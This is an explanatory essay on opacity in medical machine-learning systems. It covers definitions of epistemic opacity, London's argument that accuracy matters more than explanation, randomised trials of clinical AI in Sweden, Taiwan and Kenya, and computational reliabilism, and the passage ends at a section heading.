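# Opacity in machine learning and whether black-box systems can be trusted when lives are at stake

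## What makes a machine-learning system opaque

Machine learning is a way of programming computers by example. To build a program that detects lung disease, for example, developers collect past scans whose diagnoses they know and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical formula until its outputs match those diagnoses. They don't write the rules for telling a healthy lung from a diseased one. Hospitals use such programs to read scans and to estimate which patients are likely to die or get worse. Many of the formulas contain millions of adjustable numbers, and often nobody, not even the program's developers, can follow how it arrives at a particular answer.

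Philosophers use "opacity" to mean a person's inability to know the steps of a system's computation that matter for judging its output. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings are opaque to those who rely on it. Transparency, the opposite of opacity, is access to how the inner workings produce the output. Some philosophers and clinicians think a good record of accuracy is reason enough to believe a black box even when a patient's life depends on it, a position developed in the theory of computational reliabilism. Critics answer that records miss rare deadly errors, that systems fail when conditions change, and that doctors and patients are owed reasons. To weigh these arguments, it helps to know what is hidden in these systems and from whom.

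### Training a neural network

Most of the argument concerns neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function that works roughly like a threshold. The result goes on to the next layer. Designers choose the number of neurons and layers, but not the weights, which start as random numbers and change during training.

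Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Developers gather examples, each of which pairs an input (a picture, say, or a patient's record) with its correct answer, the label. They run an example through the network and compare the output with the label by means of a loss function, a formula whose value grows with the error. Then they calculate, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

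new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 0.1. If the input is 2, the output is 0.2, but the correct answer is 1. The loss, measured as squared error, is 0.8² = 0.64, and its slope is −3.2. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 0.26, which raises the output to 0.52 and lowers the loss to 0.23. In a large network, the same step changes millions or billions of weights at once, and the size of each change depends on the current values of all the others. When the loss is low enough, developers try the network on a test set of examples that were not used in training. If it does badly, they change the settings and start again.

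The training procedure is well understood. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it themselves. Anyone with access to the trained network's file can print all its weights, but Duede (2022) observes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that there is in general no way to read the resulting formula as a description of the thing it is about.

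He contrasts the network with a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each measured quantity by one number and adds up the results. If one of those quantities is age, its number is how much the prediction changes with each extra year. A weight deep inside a network multiplies a mixture of mixtures of the original measurements, and usually corresponds to nothing in the patient. Even its place in the printout means little, because the ten neurons of a layer could be listed in any of 3,628,800 orders and, as long as their weights moved with them, every output would stay the same.

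### The same task by hand and by network

Emergency doctors sometimes use a score called qSOFA (quick sequential organ failure assessment) to judge which patients with a suspected infection are in danger. It gives one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or below, a rate of 22 or more breaths a minute, and an altered mental state. A score of 2 or more counts as high risk. A lucid patient with a pressure of 95 who takes 24 breaths a minute scores 2, so the doctor flags her.

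This is an interpretable model, one simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output and dispute the steps. *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes of patients* describes one such dispute. Its researchers counted only recent changes in mental state, so they gave no point for confusion to a patient whose confusion was chronic. An earlier group had given the point to anyone with an abnormal mental state. Both groups could see the step, say what was wrong with it and measure what difference it made.

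Kwon and Baek (2020) used the qSOFA variables to build machine-learning models that predict death within three days. They built the models from the records of 19,353 patients at three Korean hospitals and tested them on 4,234 patients at a fourth. A small neural network for the same job might have three inputs, two layers of sixteen neurons and one output. It would have 353 adjustable numbers, including the constant that each neuron adds to its sum. A nurse could do all the arithmetic with a calculator and get a risk of, say, 0.31. She would have every intermediate result, but none of them would be a claim about the patient that she could dispute.

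Still, this network is not very opaque if its inputs are three yes-or-no answers. There are then only eight possible sets of answers, so anyone can run the network on all of them and write the results on a card, which is itself an interpretable model. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, the card would need more than a billion lines, and a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, each with many shades of grey. Much of the opacity comes from size, which can make simple kinds of model hard to understand too. A decision tree, a branching series of if-then questions, is easy to read when it has five branches but is too long to follow when it has a million.

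### Opaque to whom, and when

Most of this literature starts from a definition that the philosopher Humphreys (2009) gave when writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of those elements. Humphreys thought most simulations were opaque in this stronger sense, because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

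Both definitions make opacity relative to a person, and the weaker one also makes it relative to a time. The person matters because, as Humphreys remarks, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as an essential part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state. Humphreys also grants that opacity can change over time. If someone discovered exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes "impossible" in the stronger definition to mean impossible in practice, given limits on time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce what is impossible.

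Zednik also shows how much the person's role matters, using a bank's system for judging loan risk. A teller who types in an applicant's income and address needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on. An engineer repairing the system needs to know the internal variables between input and output. Roles differ in a hospital too, where a list of weights might help an engineer but would not help a patient. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses the word "perspectival" for opacity that arises only for some users of an algorithm.

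Humphreys left open what makes an element "epistemically relevant", and Stein and Raidl note that later authors often leave it vague as well. On a narrow reading only the computational steps count, while a broad reading takes in the modelling choices too. I would not treat this as a quibble over words,

 since someone who thinks that test results are all one needs to judge an output will count few of the internal steps as relevant, and will find much less opacity to worry about.

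Other philosophers define opacity differently. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and *Opacity thought through* makes the degree depend on how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. A graded definition suits medicine, where it is useful to ask how much a given doctor can check. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, rejects this approach and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of any person. If he is right, cleverer or better-trained users would not remove it.

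Humphreys later extended his account to neural networks. According to Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys attributed representational opacity to these networks because the computer, not a human, constructs their internal representations, and the content of those representations is spread across the network. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who helps to build a model by hand might choose cortical thickness as a feature to measure, and colleagues can argue about that choice. When the network constructs its own features from the raw image, it is hard to tell whether they reflect anything psychiatrists would recognise. Ratti still thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, because scientists keep control over other parts of the work.

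### Sources and levels

In a 2016 paper that many of these authors cite, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or government withholds how its system works. The second is lack of training, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself, which optimises over far more quantities at once than human reasoning can handle.

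Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what even skilled people with full access fail to see. She distinguishes three levels:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models can lack it without any machine learning, because programmers have patched them for years with fixes that have no theoretical motive.
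- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a balloon, and nobody would find that fault by reading the program.

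Creel argues that any of these can be present without the others. In neural networks, she places the main gap at the functional level. Experts know the training algorithm, and in a smaller network they can trace every neuron's response to an image, but they do not know how the learned procedure classifies the image. Duede and Davey argue that trained networks are often opaque at the structural level too.

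Anders Søgaard distinguishes training opacity from inference opacity, a distinction that cuts across these levels. Training opacity, in the definition that Stein and Raidl report, means that experts cannot say how a network's parameters came out of its training data. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. A network with only two weights may be easy to read, but if its developers trained it on examples in a random order that they never recorded, nobody can reconstruct why the weights have the values they do. Conversely, a model that consists of a million frequencies, each obtained by counting, is too big to take in, even though anyone can explain where its values came from.

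Stein and Raidl doubt that even complete records would make training intelligible. They cite experiments in which researchers changed only the distribution from which they drew the random starting weights. In one experiment, the error on the test set differed by up to 12% between starting strategies. In another, a network learned its task with one starting distribution and failed to learn it at all with a different one. Developers have few principles for choosing a distribution and mostly guess. Because this sensitivity is part of how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their evidence is more directly relevant to developers than to doctors, who need to know why a system gave a particular answer for a particular patient. But training produces the learned formula, and Stein and Raidl expect that understanding one would help with understanding the other.

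### One diagnosis and the remedies for it

Creel discusses systems that weigh hundreds or thousands of small factors in a patient's record to diagnose an illness such as flu. Suppose a hospital buys one from a company that keeps the details secret. The output for a patient is "flu", but the doctor suspects food poisoning.

The company could publish the code and the weights, which would end the secrecy, but she could not read them. After a course in machine learning, she could read them about as well as the engineers do, but the engineers cannot say why the answer was flu either. A log of the run would help with a different kind of fault. It might show that the clinic's software had sent the temperature in Fahrenheit to a program that expected Celsius, or that the company had updated the model the week before. Records of the training data would reduce training opacity and might show that nearly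 all the flu cases came from a single winter, but they would not tell her why the model chose flu for this patient.

For that she might turn to a post hoc explanation, an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Creel examines a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which feeds the system inputs similar to this patient's record, observes the outputs, and fits a short weighted list of factors that reproduces the system's behaviour for such inputs. The doctor sees something like "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". Creel counts this as a partial gain in functional transparency for the one decision, but stresses that the original system never produces such a list during its computation. The doctor has a simplified description of how the black box behaves for records like her patient's, which reduces her inference opacity but does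 not remove it.

The hospital could instead drop the network and use an interpretable model, in which the list of factors is the computation. Zednik describes this as avoiding the black box problem rather than solving it. An interpretable model removes inference opacity as long as it stays small, but it doesn't prevent secrecy, since a company can keep a three-item score confidential as easily as a network.

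### Measuring accuracy

None of these remedies is necessary for finding out how often a system is right. Validation means checking outputs against cases whose correct answers are known, and it works the same way for a score on a card and for a network with a billion weights. The usual measures are easiest to see in a table. *Quick sequential organ failure assessment versus systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria* followed 1,060 patients with suspected infection in 34 Japanese emergency departments, of whom 157 died in hospital. Scaled to 1,000 patients, the results for qSOFA come out roughly like this:

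| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (2 or 3 points) | 81 | 298 | 379 |
| Not flagged | 67 | 554 | 621 |
| Total | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, here 81 of 148, or 0.55. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 554 of 852, or 0.65. The score classified 635 of the 1,000 patients correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would have classified 852 correctly but missed every death, so the percentage of correct answers alone is a poor measure of a test when the outcome is uncommon.

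Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the chosen threshold. SIRS, an older set of criteria, flagged 86% of the same Japanese patients, so it caught most of those who died (sensitivity 0.88) but also flagged most of those who survived (specificity 0.14). The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 148 patients who died with each of the 852 who survived gives 126,096 pairs. The AUC of qSOFA was 0.64, which means that the pairs in which the patient who died scored higher, plus half of the ties, made up 64% of the total. Ties are common because qSOFA has only four possible scores. The AUC of SIRS was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

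*Quick sequential organ failure assessment score combined with other sepsis-related risk factors* uses a convention in which an AUC above 0.9 is high accuracy, 0.7 to 0.9 moderate, and 0.5 to 0.7 low. The AUC doesn't account for whether a missed death is worse than a false alarm. The same model's AUC can also differ between studies, and the Japanese researchers note that earlier studies had given inconsistent results on how accurately qSOFA predicts death. Lo, Leung and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies covering some 410,000 patients, with and without suspected infections, and concluded that *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients*. Anyone can read qSOFA's three questions, which are the same everywhere, but that does not settle how well they predict death.

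## The argument that accuracy matters more than explanation, and the trials that test it

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that medicine should not make it a general rule to demand explanations from systems that, unlike qSOFA, predict well but by steps nobody can follow. Such a rule can push hospitals towards less accurate tools, which leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests.

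### London's argument

People expect experts to explain their advice, and in some fields they can. A structural engineer knows which loads and materials matter, can calculate how a bridge will behave under a given stress, and can tell a town council why it needs thicker piers. London thinks such explanations deserve trust because engineers understand the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors rarely understand causes that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to patients with unstable moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that the drug helped. London cites Aristotle's observation that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

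Plausible but false explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that this reasoning, though easy to follow, was wrong. A theory of how drugs act led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow, which also harmed patients. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had some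 theory behind it. He concludes that a careful test of whether a treatment works is often more dependable than the theory that suggested it.

London then argues that doctors' own judgement is opaque too. Suppose a patient is 84 and has kidney disease, and the trials of a drug enrolled mostly healthier people in their sixties. Her doctor has to estimate how the drug will affect her, using what he has learned from other patients and from reading. He could not list the factors he used or the weight he gave to each, and an equally qualified colleague might reach a different answer. London describes this as a model made of associations, held in the neural network inside the clinician's head and mostly inaccessible to anyone else. Handing the decision back to a doctor therefore replaces one opaque process with another that is harder to test.

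If all this is right, a system's accuracy compared with the available alternatives matters most. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Suppose two programs clear healthy people equally well, but the opaque one detects 90 of every 100 cancers and the readable one detects 85. A hospital that picks the readable program will miss five more cancers in every hundred, so it should be able to say what its patients get in return.

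The figures of 90 and 85 are only an illustration, and whether readable models are less accurate has to be settled task by task. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because although doctors don't know how the body responds to lithium, they know exactly what is in the tablet and can measure how much of it is in the blood. Nobody can say which features of a scan a neural network's output depends on, so it is harder to predict which patients it will be wrong about. London answers part of this objection. He thinks a readable model can lead people to mistake its associations for causes, and he treats the well-known pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk as a case of using a prediction to answer a question it was never meant for. His remedy is to test the system on the exact decision it will inform.

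His conclusion therefore comes with conditions:

- Regulators should limit each system to the tasks for which someone has tested it, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats.
- Developers should try the system on several data sets from varied settings, and look for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down.
- Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to them.
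- Hospitals should go on auditing it afterwards, because medical practice changes.

A company that reports a high AUC on stored records has not met the last two conditions. London also wrote in 2018 that the testing should be rigorous and independent and that regulators should enforce strict standards for it. Someone could accept his whole argument and still reject many of the black boxes on the market.

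Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at the same university, published a shorter defence of black boxes in 2019. She finds them easiest to justify when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one. An unwanted advertisement costs the seller almost nothing, while a successful one may bring in a good deal. In her own field, programs outline objects in images of a material's internal structure, and a few disputed pixels matter less than sparing graduate students hours of tedious work. She also values black boxes as a source of ideas. A network trained on pictures of the retina turned out to distinguish men's eyes from women's, a difference nobody had noticed before, and researchers went on to investigate it by other means.

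Whether a system is worth using depends on how much harm its errors do, as well as how often it makes them. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100, and each right answer brings one unit of benefit. If a wrong answer does ten units of harm, 100 uses bring 99 units of benefit and 10 of harm. If it does a thousand, the harm far exceeds the benefit, and the system is worth using only if the alternative is worse. Holm accepts comparing a system with its alternatives, and says people should use a black box even for high-stakes decisions when it gives the best results. But she regards AI that reads mammograms as uncontroversial partly because a doctor checks the answer, and she warns that a brittle model may have blind spots that cause spectacularly bad decisions. She gives little support to using a system whose rare mistakes kill people and whose output nobody checks.

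### The comparison with human judgement

London's remark about the opacity of doctors has grown into a separate argument that critics hold machines to a standard people have never met. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) draw on psychology to make this case. Intuitions and hunches drive many human choices, and people are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. A judge's written reasons do not describe what went on in her brain, and nobody asks her for such a description. Zerilli and colleagues therefore object to a proposal in a 2018 UK House of Lords committee report to keep AI out of decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless it can fully explain them. They support a right to an explanation, but they think a machine's explanation needs no more detail than the few main factors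 a person would cite.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their reasoning to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

Even if people are just as opaque as machines, that may not excuse the machines, since it could equally mean that doctors ought to explain themselves better. There may also be good reasons to treat the two differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard and describes two kinds of situation that call for one. Scale seems to me another reason, because a radiologist's blind spot affects her own patients, while a fault in a widely sold program affects every hospital that bought it.

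The other way is to deny that people are as opaque as networks. Most people do feel that they understand a doctor better than an algorithm, but this feeling turns out to be poor evidence. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments, each with about 400 people whom they recruited online. Participants read about a decision that either a human or an algorithm made, and rated how well they understood the process on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of them gave the rating straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail. These were the average ratings:

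| Decision | Decision-maker | Rating given straight away | Rating given after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a prisoner reoffend? | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Is a job applicant suitable? | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Does an MRI scan show disease? | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants' average rating of their own understanding fell by 1.75 points after they had to explain how a radiologist reads a scan, compared with 0.56 points after they had to explain how the algorithm does. They had evidently believed they understood the radiologist until they tried to write down an explanation.

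Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume that another human does it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. Those told it was easy felt they understood a judge better than the others did (4.64 against 3.76), but the two groups hardly differed in how well they felt they understood the algorithm (3.96 against 3.99). In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist lost most of their illusion of understanding her.

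All the participants were members of the public with no information about how these decisions are made. A colleague who has worked beside a radiologist for ten years has much better grounds for thinking he understands her. The experiments also measured how well people thought they understood each decision-maker, not how transparent radiologists and algorithms really are. The results undermine the appeal to intuition but neither prove nor refute Hill's first premise.

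A stronger reply is that patients and colleagues can question a doctor and hold her to her answer. If she says she is withholding antibiotics because the patient has no fever, colleagues will expect her to take a fever seriously in the next patient, and will object if she doesn't. Some philosophers call this mindshaping. They argue that when people state a reason, they commit themselves to acting on it, and so tend to make the statement true even if it was inaccurate when they made it.

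Studies of "choice blindness" offer some support, although they are usually cited for the other side, as evidence that people don't know their own reasons. The psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In follow-up studies, participants who chose again between the same faces kept picking the one they had defended. Another team gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions, and many adopted the opinion they had supposedly expressed. Some still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

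A doctor's reasons can come to guide her later decisions, but a post hoc explanation is a guess about why a black box made a decision and does not change how the system behaves. If LIME produces a list of symptoms that misrepresents why the system chose flu, the system processes the next patient exactly as before.

A doctor who keeps to her stated reasons is more predictable, but she isn't necessarily right. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies could explain their reasons, and by keeping to them they did the same unnecessary harm to one patient after another. Philosophers who use the mindshaping argument also cite no experiment that compares how well doctors' reasons predict their later decisions with how well explanations of a network predict its outputs. Questioning a doctor does provide a chance to object before treatment begins. That is valuable even when the doctor is less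 accurate than the machine, but a hospital can't learn from it which of them will save more patients.

### Trials of opaque systems

Researchers can answer that last question without understanding how the system works. In a randomised trial, they assign patients or doctors by chance either to a group that uses the system or to one that does not. The groups will be similar in age, illness and everything else, apart from accidental differences that statistics can allow for. If the group with the system does better by more than chance would explain, the system caused the improvement. The result is an average over the people who took part, treated by those staff with that version of the software.

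The value of such an average depends on the trial's endpoint, the outcome it measures. In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024), Topol reported on a review of all 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by then. Most measured intermediate endpoints, such as whether doctors found a polyp in the colon or an abnormality on a mammogram, and none had a reduction in deaths as its primary endpoint.

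#### Mammograms in Sweden

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard procedure. In the other group, an AI program sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

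*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's primary endpoint, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 cases against 93. A difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%, just inside the limit.

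Other results favoured the AI group more clearly. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). The radiologists had less reading to do, so a health service could reasonably adopt the program even if it only matched the standard procedure.

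It is harder to say how many women benefited. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, a difference of about 80, but only about 11 fewer women in the AI group had a cancer appear later. Some of the remaining cancers may be slow-growing ones that would have appeared after the two years, in which case finding them early could save lives. Others may never have caused any trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Counting interval cancers cannot distinguish these possibilities, and counting deaths would take many more years. The trial also does not test London's claim that a readable program would have led to more deaths, because it compared the AI program with a second radiologist and no group was screened with a readable program.

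#### Alerts from heart traces in Taiwan

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a deep-learning model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The system sent the physician a warning when a patient in the intervention group had a higher risk score than 95% of people in earlier research. About one in ten patients exceeded this threshold, because hospital patients are sicker than average. Patients in the control group received usual care without the warnings.

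Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the two groups, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the true benefit could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), as expected if the warnings were responsible, since only those patients triggered them.

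Of these trials, this one is the best evidence for London's position, because the endpoint was death and the system was opaque in more than one way. The model is a neural network, and its weights are secret because the algorithm is proprietary, although the training code is public. Like doctors who prescribed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked, the hospitals had good evidence of benefit but no full account of its cause.

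Lin and colleagues write that it is not yet fully clear how the alerts reduced deaths. They report that patients with high-risk ECGs received more intensive care in the intervention group, and that only 0.2% of them died of heart disease, against 2.4% in the control group. If a tenth of all patients were high-risk, this comes to about two deaths against nineteen, too few for a precise estimate. In the control group, patients with high scores died more often from cancer and sepsis as well as heart disease, so the model appears to detect serious illness in general.

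Not knowing the cause makes it hard to predict where else the alerts would work. If they saved lives by getting patients into intensive care sooner, a hospital with no free intensive-care beds might gain nothing. If they mainly prompted a busy physician to take another look, a much simpler alert might do as well. The risk score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, which nurses work out from vital signs and anyone can read. A third group of patients whose doctors received alerts based on that score would have shown whether the neural network added anything, but the trial had only two groups. Thirteen of the researchers may benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm, which is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the trial.

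#### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, have reached clinics more recently. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most of the patients. Its record system includes AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check what the officer enters. AI Consult suggests diagnoses and treatments and shows a green, yellow or red signal, but the officer may ignore its advice.

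The first results were promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool, and found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The team came from Penda Health and OpenAI, and the study was not a randomised trial. Its endpoint was also error, as judged by reviewing physicians, and many errors in primary care make no difference to the patient, who would have recovered anyway.

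*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial, run between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer might have remembered the tool's advice for one patient when treating the next. The primary endpoint, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

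These percentages are slightly worse for the group with the tool, but the adjusted result favours the tool. The officers in the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while a second supplied 90 and 585. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers found that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could still be due to chance. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model cost about four US cents per patient, or roughly eight dollars for each failure prevented if the effect is real.

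Independent clinicians rated the officers' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when the officers had used the tool, but antibiotic and antimalarial prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably improve. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the senior author Bilal Mateen calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering". According to the same announcement, deaths and hospital admissions are so rare in primary care that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them. Six people died during the Kenyan trial, compared with some 600 in Taiwan. A trial can use death as its endpoint where many patients are dying, but one in an ordinary clinic has to measure a less severe outcome.

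The result also depends on what the officers did with the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered their decisions about whether to follow it justified in 28%. A better model might therefore have changed little, and the same model might have achieved more if the officers had used it differently. The trial measured the combined effect of the model and the officers' use of it, and separating the two requires laboratory experiments on clinicians.

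A trial can find no sign of harm on average even when the tool gives bad advice in some cases. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had reviewed 1,469 records from the same clinics for July to September 2024. The tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, or 7.8%. Such advice would not raise the failure rate if the officer disregarded it or the patient got better anyway.

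Such results can also go out of date quickly. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, identifies the model in the trial as ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it was two years old when the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. London's comparison with drugs is least convincing here. Lithium has not changed in fifty years, so old trials of it still count. A clinic that replaces its language model must either repeat the trial or assume that the new model is at least as good for its patients.

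Google's medical chatbot AMIE is at an earlier stage of testing. In October, Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) that the journal had published a study of the chatbot in a working primary care clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at a single hospital. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the patients fared better or worse than if a doctor had taken their histories.

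## The theory that reliability justifies belief without transparency

A trial can show whether a system helps a hospital's patients on average, but a doctor looking at a single output needs to know whether she has good reason to believe it. If the program's answer is "flu" and nobody can follow how it got there, it isn't obvious whether she now knows the patient has flu or is taking a chance by believing it. Some defenders of black boxes adapt a theory about human belief to argue that the system's reliability can justify her belief.

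### Reliable processes

In his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?", the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. His theory, called process reliabilism, differs from a traditional view on which people are justified in believing something only if they can give good reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* reports that a number of philosophers later recognised the paper as a turning point.

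On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if that process is a black box to the believer. A child who sees a dog in daylight is justified in believing that there is a dog in front of her because eyesight in daylight is usually right, though she knows nothing about retinas or nerves. Horoscopes are unreliable, so a man who reads in one that he will receive a letter is not justified in believing it, even if the letter comes.

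The philosopher Juan Durán has spent more than a decade adapting this idea to computers. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied it to computer simulations, most of which Humphreys had called essentially opaque. Their theory, computational reliabilism, is that belief in an output is justified if a reliable system produced it, even if no one can follow how. Goldman did not require the child to know that her eyes are reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect people who rely on a computer to give reasons for thinking it reliable, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. These reasons, called reliability indicators, are evidence from outside the computation, such as validation tests or a history of use.

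Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary black box that calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a given dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, and a reliable system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their formal definition compares a reliable program with one that has been right by luck. If each has got twenty doses right, the reliable program's next doses are more likely to be right. Staff therefore need evidence that the twenty correct doses were not luck, but the definition doesn't specify how reliable a program has to be.

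### Four indicators for a chemotherapy dose

Durán and Jongsma describe dose-AI in only a few lines, so some invented details help show what each of the four original indicators involves.

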